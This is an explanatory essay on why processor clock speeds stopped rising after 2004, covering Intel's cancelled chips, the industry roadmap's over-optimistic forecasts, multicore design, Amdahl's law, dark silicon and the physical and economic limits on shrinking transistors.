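Intel's first desktop processor at the 90-nanometre node was Prescott, a new version of the Pentium 4 that went on sale early in 2004. It used more power than the 130-nanometre chip it replaced. The Register's *Intel to 'ditch' Pentium 4 core after Prescott* (2004) contrasted it with Dothan, an Intel laptop processor made at the same node. Dothan used less power than its predecessor, although the chip was almost twice as large, and it performed about as well as a Pentium 4 at a much lower clock speed. Because Prescott and Dothan came from the same manufacturing process, leaky transistors can't fully explain Prescott's heat. Intel had designed the Pentium 4 around a high clock speed, which it needed to perform well.

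On 7 May 2004 Intel cancelled Prescott's successor, Tejas, along with a related server processor called Jayhawk. Both had been due in the second quarter of 2005. Intel moved the engineers to chips with two processor cores.

Accounts differ on why Intel cancelled its Tejas processor. Intel spokesman Bill Kircos told IT World Canada that the decision had nothing to do with engineering or manufacturing difficulties, and that bringing dual-core chips forward made more business sense. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributed the decision to continuing trouble with making high-frequency chips at 90 nanometres and with their power consumption. Later in May 2004, MacDailyNews' *Intel hits 'thermal wall' with inefficient microprocessors* quoted John Markoff of the New York Times, who reported that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" and was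 disbanding one of its most advanced design groups.

The business and thermal explanations are compatible. Two slower cores became the better product because a single core could no longer get much faster within the power limit. The evidence about Tejas is limited. KubeDojo repeats a leaked figure of about 150 watts at 2.8 GHz, but it comes from trade reports about early samples and is weak evidence of how the chip Intel would have sold would have performed.

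The 4 GHz chip that Intel abandoned in autumn 2004 was a faster version of the existing Pentium 4. It is often confused with Tejas, which Intel cancelled in a separate decision. According to *Pentium 4 upgrade is scrapped by Intel*, a news report reposted on a Vegas Creative Software forum, the company instead offered a 3.8 GHz processor with twice the cache. Intel could still put more transistors on a chip, and it used them for memory.

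### Clock speeds in the industry roadmap

The roadmap's clock speed forecasts were good until speeds stopped rising. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduced the table from the 2001 edition, which forecast 1.7 GHz in 2001, 4.0 GHz in 2004 and 6.7 GHz in 2007. Intel's 3.8 GHz was only 5 percent below the figure for 2004, but clock speeds on desktop processors hardly rose over the next three years.

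The 2005 edition of the ITRS appeared after Intel had cancelled both Tejas and the 4 GHz Pentium 4, yet it forecast higher clock speeds than the 2001 edition. Its table gives 5.2 GHz for 2005, 9.3 GHz for 2007 and 73 GHz for 2020. Most of the increase for 2007 came from a changed assumption about pipelines. The 2001 edition assumed a shortest cycle of 16 inverter delays and the 2005 edition assumed 12, which by itself makes the clock a third faster. After 2007, the forecast clock speed grows by 17.2 percent a year, the target rate for transistor improvement. The table shows the fastest clock on a chip, which need not drive every part of it, so the figures can be somewhat higher than advertised speeds. That doesn't explain why the 2007 forecast was more than twice what desktop processors reached that year.

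ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) halved the clock speed forecast for 2007 made two years earlier, to 4.7 GHz, and projected growth of about 8 percent a year, to 14.3 GHz in 2022. According to a note, clock speed growth had recently slowed, and designers would have to trade speed against power to stay within 200 watts per chip. Transistor speed was still forecast to grow 17 percent a year. By the 2011 edition, the forecast growth rate for clock speed had fallen to about 4 percent.

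The next table applies each of the three rates to the same starting point, 4.7 GHz in 2007, for 15 years.

| Edition | Growth per year | Clock speed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 17.2 percent | 51 GHz |
| 2007 | 8 percent | 15 GHz |
| 2011 | 4 percent | 8.5 GHz |
| Actual, fastest Intel desktop processor | 1.4 percent | 5.8 GHz |

Using a common starting point makes the growth rates comparable, but it understates the error in the 2005 edition, whose own starting point was twice as high. That edition's actual forecast, extended by two years at 17.2 percent, passes 100 GHz in 2022, which is about 17 times too high. The last row also uses a favorable figure, because the 5.8 GHz processor has a guaranteed base speed of only 3 GHz. Each revision brought the forecast growth rate closer to the actual one, but even the last forecast was too high.

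### Did the experts see it coming?

Sebastian Nickel, a researcher working for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), went through successive editions of the industry's roadmap. He concluded that people in the industry had known about the limits long before they became critical, but had not known whether anyone would find a way around them. Dennard and his colleagues noted in 1974 that leakage below the threshold voltage does not scale with the rest of the transistor. According to KubeDojo, Intel engineer Shekhar Borkar warned in 1999 that further scaling would push the power density of processors past manageable levels.

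Nickel was puzzled that the ITRS clock-speed forecasts stayed so high regardless. The editions from 2001 on listed reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling in each generation, but by his reading, maximum chip power joined that list only in 2007. Power did first appear as a separate item that year, but the 2005 ITRS chapter had already named heat as a reason not to deepen pipelines further. It also stated that processors designed in the existing way would exceed the power limit nearly fourfold by 2020. The 73 GHz forecast appeared in the same edition.

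He also reported that the voltage forecasts became dramatically more pessimistic in 2007, but the tables do not show this between the 2005 and 2007 editions. Both list 1.1 volts for 2007 and 0.7 volts for 2019, with small differences in between. The large change in the forecast came earlier, between 2001 and 2005.

One explanation for the high clock figures is that they were targets. Nickel noted that the roadmap calls its numbers targets, especially where engineers did not yet know how to reach them. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) likewise reported that key targets for performance and leakage drove the transistor projections. The engineers first decided how fast transistors ought to become, then worked out what kind of transistor they would need. According to the 2005 chapter on processors, they had treated past clock trends as requirements for future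 transistors, which led to thinner insulation and more leakage. These requirements called for transistors that would run even hotter, although heat had already made the clock trend unsustainable.

However, the documents were not consistent about their purpose. The foreword to ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001) presents the roadmap as a prediction of the industry's main trends for the next 15 years, so an outsider could reasonably have read the tables as forecasts.

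Nickel wrote to several people in the industry and asked whether the earlier editions contained forecasts that missed the breakdown, or just ambitious targets that were kept until failure became inevitable. Most replies explained the physics. Only Dennard addressed the question, though he answered about Moore's law and Nickel had asked about speed and voltage. Dennard said he could not comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts, but that prediction was difficult and betting against Moore's law had often been a losing game. He thought Texas Instruments had given up far too early.

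Nickel concluded from this that the best bet depends on the payoffs as well as the probabilities. Suppose that preparing for faster chips costs a company 1 unit, and that being unprepared when its rivals succeed costs it 10. It should prepare whenever its rivals' chance of success is above 10 percent. A chip maker can therefore be sensible to plan for a clock speed that it will probably fail to reach. Someone who uses that planned speed to forecast computing power treats a 10 percent chance as the expected outcome.

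### Extrapolation and mechanism

Luke Muehlhauser, who directed MIRI at the time, used the end of rising clock speeds as an example in an essay on forecasting. He distinguished the outside view, in which a forecaster expects a trend to behave as it or similar trends have before, from the inside view, in which the forecaster studies the mechanism behind the trend. He argued that the outside view works best when there are comparable cases with a similar causal structure, and the inside view when people understand the mechanism well and there are few similar cases. He put single-processor speed in the second category because the trend had held for decades and then broke in 2004 for reasons that engineers could describe. For harder questions, he recommended combining several models and adjusting the result.

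The roadmap offers a way to test his claim. Everything needed to check the 2005 clock forecast against Dennard's formula was in the same edition. Between 2007 and 2020 its tables have the finest wiring shrink from 68 nanometres to 14, a factor of 4.86. On a chip of constant area, the number of transistors then grows 23.6-fold and the capacitance of each falls to 0.206 of its old value. The voltage falls from 1.1 volts to 0.7, which multiplies its square by 0.405, and the clock speed rises 7.88-fold. The power therefore changes by a factor of

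23.6 × 0.206 × 0.405 × 7.88 = 15.5

while the permitted power rises by 5 percent. This calculation overstates the excess, because much of a processor is cache and most of a cache is idle in any one cycle. The roadmap's own estimate of nearly fourfold is the better one. Either way, the clock forecast was incompatible with the power limit a few pages further on.

Studying the mechanism would thus have beaten extrapolation in 2005, as Muehlhauser held. But the people who understood the mechanism best also published the 73 GHz projection, and their table extended the old trend despite their warnings. The mechanism was also a poor guide to timing. When Borkar gave his warning in 1999, Intel's fastest processors ran at about 0.6 GHz. Clock speeds then rose roughly sixfold before they stalled, so a forecaster who acted on the warning immediately would have been wrong for five years.

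Before 2004, clock speeds and transistor counts both rose in nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, so the charts did not show which trend would end. Raising clock speeds required lowering the voltage, and temperature limited how far it could fall. Raising transistor counts required smaller features or larger chips, and neither depended on a lower voltage. Even careful readers confused the two trends. A writer on forecasting cited Nickel's work as evidence that Moore's law had broken down around 2005, and corrected the text after Nickel pointed out that his subject was Dennard scaling.

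### Computation per joule

Once the power of a chip is fixed, its speed depends on how much computation it gets out of each joule of energy:

computations per second = computations per joule × watts

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, reported in 2010 that computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years for roughly half a century, a trend known as Koomey's law. In 2016, he and Sam Naffziger found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000.

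The expected rates can be estimated from the power formula, in which the energy for one switch is proportional to *C* × *V*². If a new generation arrives every two years, Dennard's recipe cuts that energy to 0.34 of its previous value each time, so computations per joule double every 1.3 years. If the voltage is fixed, only the capacitance falls, and the doubling takes 3.9 years. Both of Koomey's rates lie between these two, and the second is consistent with a voltage that was still falling, but much more slowly than before. The comparison is rough because Koomey's data go back to vacuum-tube computers, to which Dennard's rule does not apply, and because better circuit design also saves energy.

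Before 2000, energy efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, an 83-fold gain over ten years. Transistor counts under Moore's law grow 32-fold in the same time, so a chip maker could use all the new transistors and raise the clock speed as well. Since then, efficiency has doubled every 2.6 years, which is only a 14-fold gain over ten years. At constant power consumption, a forecaster who converted transistor counts directly into computing performance would have overestimated the result by a factor of about 2.2 after a decade.

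The 2.6-year figure is an average over many kinds of computer, and a company that focuses on efficiency can improve faster. AMD reported that its mobile processors became 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey credited improved design and optimisation.

The energy efficiency of chips is not close to a physical limit. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu used a simple model of conventional chips and found that efficiency could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000. At one doubling every 2.6 years, that would take 15 to 26 years.

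## What chip makers did with the extra transistors

After 2004, each new process node still let designers fit about twice as many transistors in the same area, but chips could no longer switch them all at full speed within their power limits. Designers could use the extra transistors to do more work in each clock cycle, enlarge the caches, widen the vector units, add cores or build special-purpose circuits. These options differ in how much power they use and whether they speed up programs without changes to the code.

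### More work per cycle

A core can carry out several instructions at once if none of them needs the result of another. Engineers call this instruction-level parallelism. To find such instructions, the core has circuits that look ahead in the program, reorder the work and predict the outcome of branches, the points where a program takes one of two paths. Programmers don't have to do anything to benefit. Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis (2025), in the standard textbook *Computer Architecture*, calculate that by 2003 design improvements had made the best processors 7.5 times as fast as better manufacturing alone would have. In lecture slides, Hennessy (2020) attributed a gain of about 10 to 20 times to instruction-level parallelism and about 4 times to wider words, which let a processor handle larger numbers in one step.

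By the late 2000s, adding transistors to a core had become an inefficient way to make it faster. According to Pollack's rule, which comes from measurements of successive Intel processors, the performance of a core grows with the square root of the number of transistors in it. A core with twice the transistors is 1.41 times as fast and uses roughly twice the power.

Guessing also wastes energy, because after a wrong guess the core throws away its work on the instructions that followed. A core may have 60 instructions in progress, about 15 of them branches. To predict all 15 correctly 90 percent of the time, it has to predict each one with 99.3 percent accuracy, since 0.993^15 = 0.90.

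### Larger caches and wider vector units

Caches help because main memory is slow. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) assumes that a 45-nanometre Intel processor takes 3 cycles to read from its nearest cache and 426 cycles to read from main memory. If 2 percent of reads go to main memory and the rest to the nearest cache, the average read takes 11.5 cycles. If a larger cache halves the share that goes to main memory, the average falls to 7.2 cycles. Any program that repeatedly uses the same data benefits from a larger cache without changes to its code, until the cache can hold all of that data.

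A cache uses many transistors but little power, because most of it is idle at any moment. In 2011, Shekhar Borkar, an Intel engineer, and Andrew Chien, a computer scientist, worked through the example of a 45-nanometre chip of 100 square millimetres. The chip could hold 16 megabytes of cache alone and use less than 10 watts. If it were filled with processor-core logic instead, it would have 75 million transistors and use almost 90 watts. Within a 65-watt limit, it could have 50 million logic transistors and 6 megabytes of cache, which matches Intel's 45-nanometre dual-core design. At the usual six transistors per bit, that cache accounts for about 300 million transistors, or six out of every seven on the chip. Adding cache can therefore double a chip's transistor count while the circuits that calculate hardly grow.

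A vector unit applies one instruction to several numbers at a time. A 128-bit unit adds four pairs of 32-bit numbers in one step, and a 512-bit unit adds sixteen. Widening the unit requires more arithmetic circuits but few additional circuits to fetch and schedule instructions, so it raises a chip's peak FLOP/s with relatively few extra transistors. Programs that repeat the same operation on long rows of numbers, such as those for images, sound and matrices, gain the most, while programs that take a different path at almost every step gain very little. Old programs need recompiling before they can use the wider instructions.

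### Two slow cores against one fast core

The case for several cores follows from the power formula, in which power is proportional to the number of transistors, the square of the voltage and the clock speed. A core that runs more slowly can also run at a lower voltage. Suppose that the two fall in proportion, which is roughly true as long as the voltage stays well above the transistors' threshold. Two cores at 80 percent of the original speed and voltage then use

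2 × 0.8² × 0.8 = 1.02

times the power of one core at full speed. Together they carry out 1.6 times as many instructions per second. A single larger core with the same number of transistors would be only 1.41 times as fast by Pollack's rule, and would use about twice the power.

The advantage comes entirely from the lower voltage. If the voltage can't fall, each of the two cores must run at half speed to stay within the same total power, and together they do no more than the original core. The leakage that ended Dennard scaling therefore limits this method too. Eight cores with the same total power as the original would each run at half its speed and half its voltage, or 0.55 volts instead of 1.1, which is not far above a threshold of 0.3.

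A program that runs as a single sequence of steps uses only one of the two slower cores and takes 25 percent longer than before. A program has to split at least 40 percent of its work between the cores to run as fast as it did before.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits what parallel processors can do for the whole. If a share *p* of the work can run on *n* cores at once and the rest needs a single core, then

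speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*)

For a program with *p* = 0.95 on 16 cores, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.059), or about 9.1. With unlimited cores, the second term disappears and the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, because the sequential twentieth of the program still takes as long as it does on one core.

| Parallel share of the work | 2 cores | 4 cores | 16 cores | 64 cores | Unlimited cores |
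|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95 percent | 1.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 15.4 | 20 |
| 99 percent | 2.0 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 100 |

Going from one core to two speeds up a 95 percent parallel program nearly as much as doubling the clock speed. Going from 16 cores to 64, which is two doublings, speeds it up by less than that first doubling did. These figures are optimistic because they leave out the time cores spend exchanging data and waiting for one another.

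However, the formula assumes that the problem stays the same size. Someone with more cores may process a larger image or run a finer simulation rather than finish the same job sooner. The parallel part of the work then often grows while the sequential part stays about the same, so *p* rises.

### Warnings to programmers

Herb Sutter, then chair of the C++ standards committee, explained the consequences to programmers in "The Free Lunch Is Over", which they were discussing online by December 2004 and which appeared in print in March 2005. The free lunch was the speed that programs gained from each new processor without any work by programmers. For thirty years it had come from higher clock speeds, better execution of instructions and larger caches. Sutter expected the next gains to come from hyperthreading (running two streams of instructions on one core), multicore chips and caches. Of these,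 only larger caches speed up a program written as a single sequence of instructions.

Programmers who wanted more performance would have to write concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time. An article in ACM Queue observed in 2005 that mainstream developers had been able to ignore concurrency for 30 years. Concurrency is difficult because parts that share data can overwrite each other's results or wait for each other forever, and these faults may appear only in some runs. *Concurrency* (2004), a blog post about Sutter's article, complained that "what we have now sucks" and called for much better support from programming languages.

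Berkeley researchers from several fields spent nearly two years discussing the move to parallel chips. Their December 2006 report, *The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research* (Asanovic et al., 2006), described the move as a retreat from the difficulty of building faster single processors, not as a breakthrough. The industry planned to double the number of cores with each generation while keeping old programs compatible. The group thought this might work for two to eight processors but would bring diminishing returns beyond that.

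"The Landscape of Parallel Computing Research: A View from Berkeley" (2006) proposed designing for thousands of simple cores per chip from the start. To avoid designing around existing software, it suggested testing designs against 13 basic patterns of computation and communication, called dwarfs. It also recommended autotuners, which try many versions of a routine on a particular machine and keep the fastest.

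The report also argued for combining one large, fast core with many small ones. Amdahl's law and Pollack's rule together show the benefit. On a chip with room for 16 small cores, a designer can replace four of them with one large core that is twice as fast. For a program that is 95 percent parallel, the speed-up is then

1 ÷ (0.05 ÷ 2 + 0.95 ÷ 14) = 10.8

compared with 9.1 for 16 small cores. Desktop processors did eventually go this way, although with far fewer cores than the group had in mind. Intel's Core i9-13900K of 2022 has 8 large cores and 16 small ones.

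### The dark silicon forecast

In 2011 Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues estimated how much further multicore chips could improve. They combined a transistor forecast, a description of the best available cores and a model of how parallel programs run on many cores to make projections for five chip generations, from 45 to 8 nanometres.

"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" used two forecasts for transistors. The industry roadmap of 2010 implied that clock speed would rise by 31 percent per generation while the power of a core fell by 35 percent. In a more conservative forecast by Borkar, clock speed rose by 6 percent per generation and power fell by 23 percent.

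For cores, the study collected the performance and power of 152 real processors. It used 20 Intel and AMD models made at 45 nanometres to work out the least power a core needs for a given performance, and estimated the least area from photographs of four designs. Power rises steeply at the highest performance levels. A core of Intel's small Atom processor used 1.9 watts, while a core of Intel's fastest desktop processor used 31 watts.

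The chip's cores, excluding the larger caches, were limited to 111 square millimetres and 125 watts. Four of Intel's fastest cores at 45 nanometres used that much area and power, and they were also the baseline for measuring speed-ups. The test programs were the 12 in PARSEC, a benchmark suite for parallel computing. The share of each program that could run in parallel ranged from 75 to 99.99 percent.

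For each program and each generation, a computer search then tried every kind of core on the curve. It added cores until the chip reached its area or power limit, or until doubling their number would raise performance by less than 10 percent. The search covered chips with identical cores, chips that mixed large and small ones, and two kinds that could switch between large and small cores as needed. It also covered GPU-like designs with many simple cores and small caches.

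| Result at 8 nanometres | Roadmap forecast | Borkar's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up, conventional cores | 7.9 | 3.5 |
| Average speed-up, GPU-like cores | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Largest speed-up for one program | 46.6 | 10.9 |

Doubling performance in each generation would have given a speed-up of 2^5 = 32, about four times the forecast of 7.9. The paper calls this a "nearly 24-fold gap", but 24 is the result of subtracting 7.9 from 32, not dividing 32 by 7.9. A speed-up of 7.9 by 2024 is growth of 16 percent a year. The paper's conservative forecast has a best-case average speed-up of 3.7, or about 14 percent a year over ten years.

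Under the roadmap forecast, 21 percent of the area for cores would be dark at 22 nanometres and more than half at 8, because a core's power use would fall more slowly than its area. In one of the paper's examples, a core from an Intel laptop processor occupied 22.3 square millimetres and used 15.6 watts. By 8 nanometres its area would shrink 31-fold, to 0.71 square millimetres, but its power only about 8-fold, to 1.88 watts. The area budget would then have room for 156 such cores, which would use 294 watts. The power budget would be enough for only 67, so 57 percent of the area would have to stay off.

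Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues counted chip area as dark if heat kept it from being used or if more cores would not have helped the program. Better software or better cooling alone would not have been enough. When they raised the parallel share of every program to 99 percent, power still limited most programs to a speed-up of only about 15. When they instead raised the power budget to 500 watts, eight of the twelve programs still had a speed-up below 10.

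Most of the researchers' assumptions raised the chip's predicted performance. They assumed that cores never waited for one another, that memory accesses did not interfere with each other, and that performance rose in proportion to clock speed. When they compared the model with measurements and simulations, it usually overestimated performance. The roadmap forecast was especially optimistic, with the laptop core rising from 3.06 to 11.78 GHz. Borkar's figures implied a rise to about 4.1 GHz, which is much closer to what happened.

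Some assumptions had the opposite effect, such as that the chip's area and power would never grow and that future cores would be scaled-down versions of designs from around 2008. The results depended heavily on the type of program. For ray tracing, a method of drawing realistic images, the best chip at 8 nanometres had 4,864 cores and only 8 percent of its area was dark.

"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" warned that the multicore era could end as early as 2014. It also warned that Moore's law could end well before manufacturing reached its limits, because nobody would pay for transistors they could not use. Neither happened, and buyers with enough parallel work paid for larger chips and more power.

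### Special-purpose circuits

Borkar and Chien were more optimistic about the same problem, but they too thought that adding cores alone would not be enough. Processor performance had grown 1,000-fold in twenty years, so matching that pace would require a 30-fold gain in the next ten. Within a fixed power budget, they expected the number of logic transistors to grow only threefold by 2018, to 150 million, and clock speeds to rise 15 percent per generation, doubling over the period. Six cores of the existing size would then provide six times the throughput of the dual-core chip of 2008.

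Smaller cores provide more total throughput. By Pollack's rule, a core with a fifth of the transistors has √(1/5) = 0.45 of the performance. Thirty such cores fit into the same budget and provide 13 times the old throughput, but each runs a sequential program less than half as fast as a large core. A mixture of large and small cores provides about 11 times the old throughput and keeps some of the sequential speed. These estimates are similar to the dark silicon forecast or somewhat above it, and all are far short of 30 times.

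To close the gap, Borkar and Chien proposed running many small cores close to the transistors' threshold voltage. They expected this to make each operation about ten times as energy-efficient, though the cores would run much more slowly. They also wanted programs and chips to move data as little as possible. A processor that performs 3 trillion operations a second, each involving three 64-bit numbers, moves 576 trillion bits a second. At 0.1 picojoules per bit for each millimetre, moving them one millimetre takes 58 watts, nearly the whole power budget of a desktop chip. Moving them a tenth of a millimetre takes 6 watts.

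The other proposal was to use circuits built for one kind of task, such as decoding video or encrypting data. For suitable tasks, these circuits can be 50 to 500 times as energy-efficient as a general-purpose core, but programs that don't perform those tasks gain nothing. Such circuits suit a chip with more transistors than it can power at once, because a circuit that is off takes up area but uses hardly any power.

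Before 2004, a special-purpose chip was often a poor investment because general-purpose processors soon caught up with it. Thompson (2020) calculated how many chips a company would have to make to justify designing its own. If general-purpose processors improve by 48 percent a year, a chip that is twice as fast loses its lead in under two years, and the company needs to make about a million. If they improve by 8 percent a year, the lead lasts nine years and 81,000 chips are enough. For a chip that is 100 times as fast, the same slowdown reduces the number from 83,000 to 15,000. The slowdown made specialisation profitable in markets that had been too small for it.

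### How much faster did a single program become?

Hennessy and colleagues have tracked processor performance since 1978 with SPEC, a set of standard test programs. The last column of the table shows the growth over two years, for comparison with Moore's law.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52 percent | 1.7 years | 2.3 times |
| 2003–2011 | 23 percent | 3.3 years | 1.5 times |
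| 2011–2015 | just under 12 percent | 6 years | 1.25 times |
| Since 2015 | 9 percent | 8 years | 1.2 times |

From 1986 to 2003, performance grew faster than Moore's law, because each new generation brought faster transistors and better designs as well as more transistors. After 2003 it grew more slowly, at 23 percent a year, but that still produced a fivefold gain by 2011, while clock speeds barely rose. The substitutes for clock speed worked for ordinary programs for a while, so new chips continued to speed up existing programs after 2004, though by less than before.

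The figures for recent years are less certain. The opening chapter of the textbook's previous edition, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), put growth since 2015 at 3.5 percent a year, which would mean a doubling every 20 years. If that was right up to 2018, growth must have recovered to about 13 percent a year by 2022 to produce the newer average. The scores also overstate what one core can do, because since 2007 the best ones have come from compilers that automatically split parts of a program across several cores.

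Compounding the rates in the table gives a gain of about 3.8 times from 2008 to 2018, close to the 3.7 that Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues forecast from Borkar's figures. The agreement is partly luck, because their forecast was for highly parallel programs using a whole chip, while most SPEC programs are largely sequential. Their assumption about individual cores is a more informative comparison. Under Borkar's forecast, a core of unchanged design would become only 34 percent faster over the five generations. Real programs gained much more than that, even allowing for the help from compilers, which suggests that designers kept finding improvements that were excluded from the model. The roadmap version was too optimistic. It implied a gain of 7.9 times between 2010 and 2024, whereas the measured rates give 4.2 if growth of 9 percent a year continued through 2024.

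Transistor counts had become a poor guide to how fast ordinary programs ran. Hennessy and colleagues compare an Intel processor from about 2010, which had 1.17 billion transistors, with Apple's M2 from 2022, which had 20 billion. The count rose 17-fold, while the SPEC rates imply that programs ran about 3.5 times as fast. They say the M2 had a fifth of the transistors that Moore's law predicted, but it is a laptop chip, and Nvidia's much larger H100 had 80 billion in the same year. Even so, a larger chip would have done little to speed up a sequential program.

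Processor performance per dollar also grew more slowly. By Thompson's figures, it rose 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, 29 percent from 2004 to 2008, and 8 percent from 2008 to 2013. He also calculated that if clock speed had kept growing at its 1985 to 2002 rate, processors would have reached 270 GHz by 2018. He compared this with a real processor that had six cores running at 4 GHz. A program that kept all six cores busy had 24 billion cycles a second, while one that had not been rewritten since 2002 used a single core and had 4 billion.

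## Whether transistors were about to stop shrinking

Extra cores, larger caches and special-purpose circuits all take more transistors, so progress after 2004 depended on manufacturers continuing to shrink them. In the late 2000s there were three arguments that they would soon have to stop. Parts of a transistor were only a few atoms thick, the light used to print chips had a wavelength several times the size of the features, and each generation of factories cost more than the last. An atomic limit would stop every manufacturer, while a cost limit would stop only those that could not sell enough chips to pay for the next factory.

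### Atoms and tunnelling

The "2 nm" process node contains no transistors 2 nanometres long. *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory* (Koch and Patel, 2025) puts the gate lengths of the most advanced chips at 10 to 20 nanometres. A silicon atom is 0.21 nanometres wide (Fortune, 2024), so these gates are roughly 50 to 95 atoms long, while a 2-nanometre transistor would be about ten. Anyone who counted atoms from the node names would therefore have expected the limit far too early.

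Gates shrank even more slowly than the industry had planned. Allan (2010), in *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends*, projected that gate length would fall from 29 nanometres in 2009 by 30 percent every 3.8 years, which comes to about 7 nanometres in 2024. Density could still rise, because it depends on the distance from one gate to the next and from one wire to the next.

The first part of the transistor to approach the atomic limit on shrinking was the insulator between the gate and the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. An electron has a small chance of tunnelling through a barrier that it lacks the energy to cross, and that chance rises exponentially as the barrier gets thinner. In silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, removing 0.2 nanometres raises the leakage roughly tenfold, and by the mid-2000s the layer was only a little over 1 nanometre thick.

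Manufacturers had kept thinning the insulator to strengthen the gate's hold on the channel, which depends on

capacitance per unit area = κ × ε₀ ÷ thickness

where ε₀ is a physical constant and κ measures how strongly the material responds to an electric field. For silicon dioxide κ is 3.9, and for insulators based on hafnium it is around 20. A hafnium layer 5 nanometres thick therefore gives the gate about as much control as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, and far fewer electrons tunnel through it. The real gain is smaller, because hafnium insulators present a lower energy barrier and manufacturers keep a thin film of silicon dioxide underneath. The old silicon gates also worked badly with the new material, so Intel replaced them with metal ones. It announced both changes in January 2007 and sold the first 45-nanometre chips that used them late that year.

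Shortening the channel caused a different leak. As its two ends move closer together, the voltage at the output end lowers the barrier that the gate is supposed to control. In a flat transistor the gate touches the channel only from above, so current can slip through deeper in the silicon. In 2011 Intel announced a design that stands the channel up as a fin with the gate on three sides, and it began selling chips with this design in 2012 at the 22-nanometre node. In the next design, called gate-all-around, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, adopted it for its 2-nanometre generation, N2. According to Koch and Patel, TSMC claims that N2 chips run 15 percent faster than the previous generation or use 30 percent less power.

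Engineers expected electrons to tunnel straight through the channel at gate lengths below about 10 nanometres. At a conference in December 2024, Intel showed a gate-all-around transistor with a 6-nanometre gate, about 28 atoms long, that switched off almost as sharply as a conventional transistor can at room temperature. An earlier fin transistor with a 5-nanometre gate had performed very poorly. The output voltage still disturbed Intel's device about twice as much as it disturbs TSMC's N2 transistors, and making one transistor in a laboratory is far easier than making billions on a chip. Koch and Patel nevertheless concluded that 10 nanometres is not the minimum gate length for silicon. They expect the result to delay the move to channels made of other materials, because chip makers won't adopt a difficult new technology while silicon still works.

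### Printing below the wavelength

Manufacturers print a chip by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest pattern of parallel lines that one exposure can print has a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of

half-pitch = *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and *k* depends on the process but cannot be less than 0.25. In the late 2000s the industry used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Putting water between the lens and the chip raised the numerical aperture to 1.35, so the limit was 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nanometres.

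Intel's *Moores Law Backgrounder*, from 2009, reported features as small as 30 nanometres made with this light. That doesn't break the rule, because light limits how closely lines can be spaced, and a manufacturer can trim a printed line until it is thinner than the gap beside it. The roadmap that Allan presented was consistent with the formula. According to the roadmap, a single exposure was enough for a half-pitch of 45 nanometres, 32 nanometres would take either two exposures or extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and there was no proven optical solution below 22 nanometres.

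Multiple patterning got the industry past that point. In one version, the manufacturer prints a row of ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the ridges. Two walls of film remain for each ridge, so there are twice as many lines as the light printed. Repeating the process gives four times as many. With these methods and 193-nanometre light, Intel and TSMC reached half-pitches of about 20 nanometres by 2018. Every repetition adds steps that cost money and can go wrong.

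EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With the 0.33 numerical aperture of the first production machines, the limit falls to about 10 nanometres. The light comes from a metal plasma. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines, and Soft Machines puts the price of each at more than 100 million dollars.

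The 2009 roadmap listed extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography as an option for 2013. Peters (2010) reported that EUV's delay had already forced the planners to add backup methods. TSMC first used EUV in volume in 2019, for a few layers of a 7-nanometre process, and used it more widely at 5 nanometres in 2020. The people who doubted EUV's schedule were right, since it arrived about six years late, but multiple patterning kept transistor density rising in the meantime.

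### Factory costs

The market research firm iSuppli made the most specific forecast of an end. *The End of Moore's Law in Five Years?* (Feldman, 2009) reported the firm's prediction that making chips in volume would stop making economic sense below the 18- and 20-nanometre nodes, which it expected in 2014. iSuppli expected manufacturing tools to become too expensive to pay for themselves over their lifetime. A 45-nanometre factory already cost over $1 billion. The contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries had budgeted $4.2 billion for a 32-nanometre factory in New York, and Intel had committed $7 billion to upgrading its own factories.

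A more expensive factory does not by itself make transistors more expensive. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, an economist's study of chip prices and costs, uses the identity

cost per transistor = processing cost per area of good silicon × area per transistor

If a transistor's area halves, the transistor still gets cheaper as long as the processing cost less than doubles. For decades that cost hardly rose overall, because each new node raised it but occasional moves to larger wafers brought it back down. The last such move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. Intel had expected the next one, to 450 millimetres, at the 22-nanometre node, and the 2009 roadmap scheduled production for 2014 to 2016. That move never happened, so nothing offset the rising cost of each node.

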